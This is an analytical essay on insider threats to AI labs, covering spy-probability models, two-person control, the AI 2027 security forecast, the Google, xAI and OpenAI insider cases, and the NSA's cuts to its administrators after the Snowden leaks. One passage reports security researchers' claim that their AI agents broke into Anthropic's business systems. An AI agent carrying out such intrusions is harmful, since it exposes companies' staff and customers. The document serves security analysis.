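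Even the milder model makes a large difference to the witness argument. If a lone colleague has a 10 percent chance of catching an insider, and each additional colleague multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, then nine colleagues catch 22 percent of insiders and three catch 20 percent. Going from nine to three would barely reduce detection, although going to zero would still remove the protection colleagues provide. A lab could also have agents audit how people use their access, but a person would still have to act on the findings.

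Staff cuts that protect a company's legitimate secrets can also protect its misconduct, because fewer people know about it and could report it. Grimes (2016) modelled how the chance of exposing a conspiracy depends on time and the number of people involved in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. In a later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, each participant has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a given period, and the chance that at least one does is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If each person who knows about a dangerous shortcut has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is about 10 percent when ten people know and 1 percent when only one does.

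### Two people for every sensitive action

Under two-person control, a single compromised insider can't open a protected record alone. The chance that a group contains at least two is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹

where the last term removes the cases with exactly one. For 100 people at 0.5 percent, this is 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for at least one. The two also need access to the same record. With 50 people able to open each record, the expected loss falls from 22 percent to 2.6. For the two administrators of the 40-project lab, the chance that both are compromised is one in 40,000, compared with about one in 100 that at least one is.

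These figures all assume that the two people fail independently. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that a second safeguard halves the chance of failure only if the failures are independent, which they rarely are. Spies in particular have good reason to make them dependent, since an intelligence service that has recruited one administrator will want to know who holds the other key.

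Let q be the chance that a service with one compromised insider manages to get a second one on purpose. The chance that 100 people include at least two is then 9 percent plus q times 30 percent, because there is a 30 percent chance of starting with exactly one:

| Chance of getting a second insider on purpose (q) | Chance of at least two among 100 people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 24% |
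| 100% | 39% |

In the last row, the rule gives no protection if the recruiter can choose someone with access to the same records. The risk from the two administrators is even more sensitive to joint recruitment. If q is only 10 percent, the chance that both are compromised rises from one in 40,000 to about one in 1,000.

Bunn and Sagan report that about 10 percent of the crimes in one database involved several insiders. But none of the nuclear security experts in a recent survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The 10 percent is not a direct estimate of q. At a lab with two-person control, q could well be higher, because a thief who can't act alone has a reason to look for an accomplice.

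Criminals have also defeated two-person control by force. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which robbers held hostage the relatives of two officials who both had keys to the vault. The officials let the robbers in after closing time to take £26.5 million. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport, robbers threatened the only two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault, after an employee identified them. That employee may have had zero reach, in the sense used for lab records, but still exposed both guards to coercion by naming them.

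Applegate (2014), in *The Other Insiders*, proposed that dividing control among more people protects against disloyal insiders but makes the group more vulnerable to coercion. Each person may see their own part of a code as unimportant and therefore give it up more easily. This was still a hypothesis, and Applegate designed a survey to test it by comparing control by one, two and five people.

A lab could make joint recruitment harder by having software choose the second person at random for each request. In a pool of 100, a thief with one accomplice would draw that accomplice about once in 99 requests, and dozens of refused requests would look suspicious. In a pool of six, the odds would be about one in five. Bunn wrote in 2004 that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, but a very small one may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

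### AI 2027's forecast of spies inside a lab

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates how many people at a fictional leading US lab would have "privileged access", and how many of them would be leaking to China. Privileged access here means knowledge of recent secrets, not an administrator's extra computer rights. An employee has it if they are authorized to see more than 10 percent of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Twenty kilobytes is roughly 3,000 words of English, so access to about a page of the right notes would be enough. Compromised employees are those in this group who are actively leaking, as spies or under coercion.

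The last two columns below follow from Dean's numbers.

| Date | People with recent secrets | Compromised | Rate | Chance of at least one at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 99% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 95% |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 63% |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

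Dean took the starting rate of 0.5 percent roughly from the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. In the forecast, the rate doubles by the end of 2026 as national security interest in AI grows. The lab then locks down, and automation lets it do without most of its researchers while it separates the rest into silos. Dean expects the rate of compromise to stay roughly constant in this period because greater Chinese effort and tighter control of employees cancel each other out. In terms of the break-even condition, Dean assumes that t × v is close to 1.

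Cutting access from 2,000 people to 300 reduces the number of compromised employees from 20 to 3, the same as random selection would on average. So in these figures, choosing who keeps access does not lower the share of compromised employees until after April 2027. The 1,700 people who lose access still know what they learned. Dean's definition excludes them after 30 days, but a rival might still pay well for a two-month-old secret.

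Dean thinks it likely that at least one of the 200 people who remain in August would be a spy or coerced. The formula supports this if the rate is right, giving a 63 percent chance at a rate of 0.5 percent and 87 percent at 1 percent. Dean's judgement is based on a January 2025 poll of ten participants in an online AI security session. They considered a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to avoid spies, and put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person at 51 percent. For a Chinese project, they put it at 31.7 percent. A 51 percent chance implies that about 0.36 percent of the researchers are compromised, which is below Dean's lowest nonzero rate. This difference doesn't mean much with ten respondents, but the poll supports "about even" better than "likely".

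Dean then predicts that the last spy will lose access when the group shrinks from 200 to 100. A random cut of that size would remove a single spy only half the time. If the share of spies stayed at 0.5 percent, a group of 100 would most likely have none, but there would be a 39 percent chance of at least one.

The highest security level in the forecast requires a 95 percent chance that the most capable states obtain no more than one kilobyte of the most important ten kilobytes of the past month's secrets. Dean considers this level almost impossible to reach with even one spy in place. For a group of 100 to have a 95 percent chance of containing no spy, the rate of spies has to be about 0.05 percent (one in 2,000), a tenth of Dean's starting figure. A group of six could meet the same standard with a rate of 0.85 percent.

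Dean doesn't estimate how each insider's reach changes during the lockdown. If siloing works, each of the remaining 100 people may see less than before, and both the number of spies and the damage from each could fall. But if agents do most of the research and each remaining person supervises many projects, reach rises. The forecast is therefore mostly useful for estimating the chance of having a spy, and is little help in estimating how much that spy could take.

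It also leaves out people with no authorized access. Dean thought that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal important insights from a leading US lab, and cutting the research staff to 100 would not reduce that risk.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Dean expected US labs to make few significant changes to office and employee security through 2026, but they seem to have moved faster. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Dean's picture of relaxed startup offices is out of date, though these measures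 don't show that a lab could stop a well-funded effort to recruit an insider.

There are also signs of more targeting. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Constantin's report doesn't include a count, so it is unclear from the disclosure whether better vetting has kept up.

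Automation, on which the lockdown depends, has been slower than in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI doubles the pace of research by the end of 2026 and multiplies it by five in April 2027, but Anthropic still put its own speedup below twofold in August 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It did not grade the figures for compromised employees. *AI 2027 tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the predictions, found in April that many predictions about security and government were coming true early, while most about capabilities were late. By then, two of the forecasters had also moved their expected dates for automated coding forward again.

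If this pattern continues, labs may tighten security some time before agents can replace most of their researchers. They would then be vetting and monitoring thousands of people, without the savings of a staff of 100. Dean's figure of 2,000 people for December 2026 is plausible for a large lab, but no company has published a number to compare it with.

Nobody outside the intelligence services can check the figure of 20 compromised employees either. In the best-known case of 2026, an OpenAI engineer was charged in October with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that OpenAI had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. It isn't clear from the criminal complaint what the engineer meant to do with any recordings, so the case may not meet Dean's definition,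 which requires leaking to the other side.

One arrest is also weak evidence about how many spies there are. If a lab had 20 compromised employees and each had a 5 percent chance of being caught in a given year, the lab would catch one or none of them in about three years out of four. With two compromised employees, it would catch one or none almost every year. A single arrest is compatible with Dean's number and with a number a tenth as large.

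## Cases at AI companies: what insiders took and what access they used

Arrests show how insiders get secrets and how long their employers take to notice, but they are a poor measure of how many compromised insiders a lab has. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best documented at an AI company because it went through a full trial.

### Nineteen months of copying at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where the company trains its AI models. He was a mid-level software engineer, not an infrastructure administrator. Part of his job was clustering, which means linking thousands of chips so they can share one training run. This work gave him legitimate access to internal documents about Google's and Nvidia's AI chips.

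According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He began with 129 files on May 21, 2022, the same month he held a video call with the chairman of a Beijing startup. Within about three months he had uploaded nearly 600. By December 2023 the total had passed 14,000 pages, and the government alleged that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. These covered Google's chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

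Ding relied mainly on his access to material, though it was within his own specialty. He could probably have explained much of it from memory, but he could not have memorized all 4,374 screenshots.

Google's monitoring software missed the copying. A member of the security team testified that pasting the text had removed the authors' identifiers and folder names, which the software relied on to flag a problem. Ding's copying was also hard to spot among ordinary activity. Google's software logs six million uploads and downloads a day, or about 3.4 billion in the 18 months before the company first noticed anything. If each of Ding's roughly 1,200 documents counted as one event, they were about one in 2.8 million. A filter that flagged only one event in 10,000 would still have given investigators 600 alerts a day.

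The first alert came in early December 2023 and concerned 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team wondered whether Ding was planning to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator called him on December 8. Ding, who was in China raising money for his own startup, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. An intern was swiping Ding's badge in California to make it look as if he was at the office, and Google failed to notice that his laptop was somewhere else.

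Late that month, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had pitched his startup to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access about an hour later, but he had already resigned. SentinelOne's *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises* puts the suspension 27 days after the investigation began. It came 19 months after the first upload. In his last days, Ding had also tried to open a batch of intranet documents but lacked permission for some of them. Google did restrict access internally, but the 14,000 pages he took were ones he was allowed to open.

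A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but kept the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria thought Ding had eventually wanted to make money from the Chinese government, but saw no sign that he meant to give it trade secrets.

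Ding was sentenced on September 1 to one day short of a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), though Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If some secrets are worth $100 million, as Amodei said, penalties of this size won't deter many people who expect to sell one.

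Ding may not have been a compromised insider in the strict sense, which requires passing secrets to an outsider. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone, and his lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors did argue that he had shown Google's technology to a Chinese startup incubator in a demonstration video. Either way, he was working for himself, and a company that looked only for people controlled by a spy service would have missed him.

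Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It is worrying for Google that such a feeble theft went on for a year and a half before anyone there asked about it. Ding was caught largely because he promoted himself on stage in Beijing. If he hadn't, he might have flown back to China in January with the files, without Google suspecting him.

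### An engineer on the way from xAI to OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had helped to develop Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to a personal system that July, shortly before resigning, and then tried to cover it up. On this account Li used reach, as Ding had, to add files to knowledge that was going to leave anyway. xAI said that it found the copying within weeks, by reviewing security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting to having taken files.

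A federal judge temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI in September 2025. The dispute was about files, but the order also kept Li's knowledge from a rival for a time. xAI would have been very unlikely to get such an order if Li had resigned and taken nothing.

The contrast with Ding's 19 months is encouraging, if xAI's account is right. But copying many files just before leaving for a competitor is about the easiest pattern for a company to look for, whereas Ding started copying files a year and a half before he resigned.

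### A recorder behind a television

Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026, wrapped an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it in behind the television of a conference room for executives. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined the company in July 2025 and worked on its product team. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had no authority to use the room, where people often discussed proprietary research and strategy.

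If the allegation is true, Alfozan relied on a building pass and a good search tool, not on research knowledge or permission to open research records. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that before the recorder appeared, he allegedly asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. A court filing also describes him using an AI tool for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers want tighter controls on what employees can open. In this case, those controls would have had to cover calendars and travel plans as well as code.

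OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30, about two days after somebody installed it. On October 5, prosecutors say, Alfozan went back into the room and looked behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in his bag, which was elsewhere in the office. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

The device's contents were encrypted, and nobody has said publicly what it recorded, if anything. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he was days from leaving for Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His lawyers say that he bought the tickets for a paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the family would return afterward.

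Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's. He is not charged with stealing trade secrets. The judge had ordered him held in October as a flight risk, but agreed on November 24 to release him on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to treat their investigation as finished.

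Someone with a hidden microphone can steal what other people know, and automation can increase how much they learn from one room. Before the 40-project lab automated its research, a recorder in one team's meeting room would have picked up talk about one project. After automation, the four supervisors probably meet every week to compare notes on all 40, so whoever bugs that room gets a summary of the whole lab's work without access to any records. Even perfectly separated permissions wouldn't prevent this if the supervisors talk freely to each other.

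### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported at the start of October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. "Mishandling" could mean anything from a careless upload to a deliberate leak. An employer can dismiss people without proving anything in court, so the accusation hasn't been tested the way the evidence against Ding was at trial.

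The dismissals raised questions about AI oversight and independent testing that bear directly on the breadth of staff access. Safety staff are among those with the best reasons to read records from many projects. They also have reasons to talk to outsiders, because outside evaluators can check a company's claims only if somebody gives them information. A lab that cuts access to protect its secrets will find that safety reviewers have some of the widest permissions. It may then lose the staff most likely to notice that something is wrong, and those who remain may become warier of talking to evaluators, even when the company has approved it.

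An outside observer can't easily tell whether a firing of this kind is personnel security working as intended, a company punishing people for raising concerns, or a dispute about unclear rules. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to count the three cases as insider thefts.

### An outsider with an employee's reach

Everyone in the cases so far was an employee. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They said the agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet covered the dispute in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*.

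Anthropic confirmed only a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, under which it pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral maintains that it followed the standards of security research.

Even by Cathedral's account, the intruders did not steal agent records. But algorithmic insights can leak through internal messages, as in the RAND report's example of a colleague who pastes a secret recipe into a chat channel. The intruders did not have to bribe, threaten or befriend anyone, so vetting would not have helped.

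The earlier probability model counted people, but a hacker needs an account, and a lab with six trusted employees may have thousands of them because every research agent, monitoring program and connected outside service needs a way to log in. Replacing 396 researchers with agents removes 396 people a spy could recruit, but it may well increase the number of accounts a hacker could hijack if each researcher's work goes to several agents with their own credentials. A lab can limit this risk by giving each agent access only to its own project and only until the task ends, which is easier to impose on software than on researchers who expect to browse.

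### How open OpenAI's code was

How far any of these people could have got depends on what an ordinary employee could open, and there is some evidence about this at OpenAI. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the company's practices who described years of internal warnings. Staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to senior leaders and the board. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

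The main complaint was that anybody who could access OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. These people said this was because the company stored most of its code in a single repository. OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code, the model weights or other critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, described OpenAI as one of the most targeted organizations in the world and said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. One of the sources said the company moved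 a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI doesn't deny that it has a large shared repository, and the sources' complaint could be fair for most projects even if the company restricts access to the most valuable ones. The sources are anonymous and may hold grudges, but Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, made a similar point under his own name. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

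If these accounts are right, OpenAI's starting point was closer to the version of the 40-project lab where everyone could browse everything and moving to a few supervisors narrows access. This supports the view that a smaller staff is easier to guard. Hundreds of employees may already have had, for years, the wide access that worries people about automated labs.

But much of that access was hard to use. The shared repository was so dense and complicated that it may have put off some would-be thieves, and AI agents can now sift through it. An employee with access to 40 projects, who would once have needed months to find the valuable parts, can now ask an agent to find them. So the harm one person can do may rise a lot even if no one's permissions change.

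### Taking a job with a rival

The simplest way for a technique to leave a lab is for someone who knows it to take another job. In August 2022 the chairman of the Beijing startup asked Ding whether he could tell its staff about Google's intranet library, and whether there were confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He overstated the difference, since trade secret law can also cover what a person remembers, but he fairly described what companies can enforce. Even the prosecutor told the jury that leaving Google to start a business, in China or anywhere else, is not a crime.

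California law makes it easier for employees to take what they know to a competitor, because it voids nearly all agreements that would stop them from joining one. Rivals also pay well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although at least one researcher who made the move denied getting one. A company willing to pay anything like that for a researcher has little reason to risk prosecution by stealing files, because the researcher already knows the idea, can judge what to try next, and can answer questions.

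A lab's best lawful defence is to make people want to stay. Prosecutors say Alfozan told his Saudi contact that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until the shares it had promised him vested, or became his to keep. A lab that depends on six people instead of 402 can afford to promise each of them much more stock, but it would also suffer more if one of them left anyway.

A departing supervisor of many agent projects may take away more than a departing specialist, depending on how well an outline substitutes for detail. Suppose a specialist can pass on 60 percent of what one project is worth to a rival. A supervisor of ten equally valuable projects matches that by passing on 6 percent of each. If the projects are long training pipelines and the supervisor can pass on only 2 percent of each, the total is a third of what the specialist takes. If the projects produce findings as short as Chinchilla's,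 the supervisor can pass on nearly all the value of all ten.

Adding up percentages may overstate the value of what a supervisor could take, because a buyer who wants a working system may find ten outlines worthless. Ding's search for work and funding gives a little evidence of this. A recruiter passed on one Chinese company's worry that people who had learned on Google's systems might not adapt well elsewhere, because those systems were largely Google's own design. In spring 2023 the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down the startup Ding was building with the chairman, because too many technical points were missing and it wanted a fuller explanation of the implementation. Ding was a specialist, and by then he had uploaded hundreds of Google's documents. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anybody could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from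 the 105 documents at issue in the trial. The witness was testifying on Ding's behalf, and investors are not engineers at a rival lab, but both opinions suggest that large systems are hard to rebuild even from detailed notes.

A supervisor does know how the projects compare, which few specialists knew. Someone who has watched ten lines of research for a year knows which two worked and that the rest can be skipped. A rival with plenty of its own agents could fill in the missing details by experiment, and knowing which lines to pursue might save it most of the cost. So a summary will probably become more valuable as research agents improve, at least to a buyer with enough chips to run them.

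Ding spent months pasting documents into notes. A supervisor could instead ask an agent for a ten-page summary of each project, including the settings that mattered, and have something more useful than Ding's 14,000 pages by the end of an afternoon. Because the agent would write the summary from scratch, it would lack the author identifiers and folder names that Google's software looked for. To detect this, a lab would have to monitor what people ask agents to write as well as which files they move.

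### The cases that stay hidden

The table orders the cases by what the person or group mainly relied on, starting with access to documents. A dash marks a detail that cannot be settled from public accounts.

| Case | Access used | Taken, or allegedly taken | Time until the company noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Reach, within his specialty | Over 14,000 pages, 2,425 with alleged trade secrets | 18 months to the first alert, 19 to the lockout | Seven trade secret convictions, under appeal; a day less than a year in prison |
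| Xuechen Li, xAI | Reach (alleged) | Confidential files | A few weeks | Civil suit; temporary bar on some work at OpenAI in September 2025 |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Entry to the building and internal search tools (alleged) | Unknown | 2 days | Not guilty plea; release on bond |
| Three safety researchers, OpenAI | – | Confidential information, allegedly mishandled | – | Dismissal |
| Cathedral, an outsider, at Anthropic | Another company's software | Salary records and messages (Cathedral); some customer details (Anthropic) | – | Dispute over bug-bounty rules |

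Nobody in the table is known to have leaked a technique in conversation, but such leaks could still be common, because a conversation leaves no upload for a company to find. Companies may also deal with some incidents quietly. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports, between labs and with governments, second among priorities for AI security. This ranking suggests that labs don't already tell each other what has gone wrong.

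The detected cases are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Suppose labs catch half of the amateurs who steal for their own careers, but only one in twenty of the insiders trained by an intelligence service. If labs detect nine amateurs and one professional, the actual totals are about 18 amateurs and 20 professionals. Professionals would make up a tenth of the known cases but more than half of all cases. A lab that designed its defences around the known cases would prepare for insiders like Ding rather than for trained professionals.

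No known case involves someone copying the records of many research agents at once. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because there has been little time to find out. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1 percent of its research and development as recently as February 2026. If an administrator began copying agent records that month and the lab took as long to act as Google did with Ding, the administrator would keep access until September 2027.

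## The NSA's attempt to replace administrators with machines

No AI lab is known to have lost its records to an infrastructure administrator, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost secrets that way. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing material leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had helped to run the agency's computers. Two months later the NSA's director said that machines would take over most of its administrators' work, so that fewer people would have access to secrets. This is the closest historical test of the idea that automation makes secrets easier to guard, and government auditors later checked how it had gone.

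### How running the computers gave Snowden his reach

Snowden started at NSA Hawaii in spring 2012 as a systems administrator employed by Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers for other staff. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads on July 12, 2012. He used two common bulk-download tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He also wrote a short script to collect internal web pages that were numbered consecutively.

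He then used his privileged access to search colleagues' personal network drives, which his job didn't require, and copied what interested him. To open files he still couldn't reach, he talked several colleagues into giving him their login credentials. One of them later lost a security clearance and resigned. Among the stolen documents he found a test for a job in the agency's hacking unit, along with the answers, and he passed it. The unit offered him a post that would have given him access to different secrets, but he turned it down because he thought the salary was too low.

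The Department of Defense Inspector General, who audited the agency in 2016, reported that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The committee's start date is a month earlier, probably because Snowden first copied files within the network and only later moved them out. The committee thought even he probably didn't know everything he had taken. Reading it all at a minute per document would take about twelve years of full-time work.

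Snowden's duties also hid the copying. The NSA's systems raised no alarm about his large transfers because he made large transfers for work. When a fellow administrator asked about how full his personal drive was, Snowden attributed it to a task that fitted his job. "He wasn't a ghost. He wasn't that clever. He did his job," the agency's technology chief, Lonny Anderson, said in NPR's *Officials* (2013). Gjelten, who reported that story, added that Snowden was responsible for moving especially sensitive documents from a shared intranet page to a safer place. People who saw him open secret files assumed he was working.

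SBS's *Comment* argued that Snowden's top-secret clearance, rather than his post as an administrator, let him take so many secrets. Both explanations are probably right for different files. Many cleared employees may have been able to open the internal web pages, but searching colleagues' drives took an administrator's rights. Cutting the number of administrators would protect only the files on those drives.

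In March 2013 Snowden moved from administration to an analyst job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where he could open still more documents. His new desk lacked the kind of computer he had used to get files out, so he drove twenty minutes to his old desk after hours.

Snowden called the committee's report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is “Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods”* (2016). The committee hadn't interviewed him and knew his colleagues' accounts only second-hand. The report is more reliable about how he copied the files than about his character and motives, because the committee could use the NSA's forensic work on the copying.

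The committee also thought a few fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it. Without removing any administrators, the NSA could have set its systems to detect misuse of the downloading tools, disabled removable media at the desks of people who didn't need it, and required two people for every transfer to such media.

### The plan to cut 90 percent

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a cybersecurity conference in New York on August 8, 2013 that the agency was reducing its roughly 1,000 system administrators "by about 90 percent", according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes*, a Reuters story. Alexander said that people were transferring data and securing networks, work that machines would probably do better, and that automation would make the networks faster and safer. Much of the reduction was to come from a move to cloud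 computing, with machines moving and storing sensitive data, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. The agency said it had begun the work before the leaks and had since sped it up.

These happen to be the staff numbers of the two labs in the earlier probability model. The smaller lab was much less likely to have a compromised insider, but its expected loss was the same because each person had access to more.

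The NSA's cut would have had the same weakness if the remaining administrators took over the access of those who left. It is unclear how much more access they could have gained. According to The Cipher Brief's *Edward Snowden's Access to Secrets*, an administrator like Snowden had potential access to at least some of the agency's workstations, servers and network devices, which could mean anything from a few machines to most of them.

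Later that month, the security expert Bruce Schneier made the general case for fewer trusted people in *Protecting Against Leakers*. He describes each employee as having a "sphere of trust", the set of things that person can access, which an organization should keep as small as possible. For example, armored-car crews can open a cash machine to refill it, but the bank's president can't. An organization should also design its defences so that no one person can defeat them, and check that the people it trusts deserve it.

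These measures are expensive. Schneier put the cost of clearing someone for top-secret work at about $4,000, and said two-person control could as much as double personnel costs. The best defence is therefore to need fewer trusted people.

By these figures, clearing 100 administrators instead of 1,000 saves $3.6 million, which is very little for a national spy agency. The saving on two-person control is much larger. Pairing up 1,000 administrators could mean hiring another 1,000, while pairing up 100 means hiring only 100 more, for a total of 200, a fifth of the original staff. Cutting staff therefore helps mainly by making two-person control affordable. Alexander planned to do both. Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job* quotes him telling ABC News that the agency was bringing in a two-man rule and ways to track what administrators took.

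Schneier thought the cut came too late and addressed only a tiny part of the problem, since by his count as many as 4 million people held top-secret or higher clearances.

Others doubted that the cut would help at all. Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired, joked that the NSA was going "to turn 90% of its system administrators into disgruntled former employees", according to Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs*. It wasn't clear whether the agency meant to dismiss people or move them to other work. A lab that plans to replace hundreds of researchers with agents faces a similar risk, because people who expect to lose their jobs have a grievance and still have access for some months.

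Alan Kessler, who ran the data security company Vormetric, objected that the number of administrators didn't matter. "It's what they can do, because it only takes one," he said. Kessler would have kept administrators from reading sensitive data. His company had a commercial interest in that advice, but the model supports it. Cutting the reach of each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators by nine tenths would have reduced its expected loss about as much as removing nine tenths of the administrators and leaving the others' reach unchanged.

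### What the auditors found three years later

After the leaks, the NSA drew up 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, to tighten its control of systems, data and staff. Its director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress had the Department of Defense Inspector General check the claim. The resulting report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers the seven measures on privileged access that the auditors thought mattered most. The auditors visited four sites: the agency's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They didn't choose the sites at random, so their findings may not hold for the whole agency. Most of the numbers in the public version are blacked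 out.

| Measure | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Design a new model of administrator rights | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove rights they don't need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done |
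| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done |

The new model sorted administrators into tiers and limited each person's rights to assigned tasks. A lab could, for example, let its lowest tier reset passwords, its middle tier maintain one group of machines, and only its top tier change who may read what. The censored audit doesn't show how the NSA defined its tiers. Congress told the agency to apply a two-person rule to everyone in Tier 3 and some people in Tier 2, so Tier 3 presumably has the widest rights. Tiers are close to what Kessler recommended, because they reduce what each person can do even if the number of people stays the same.

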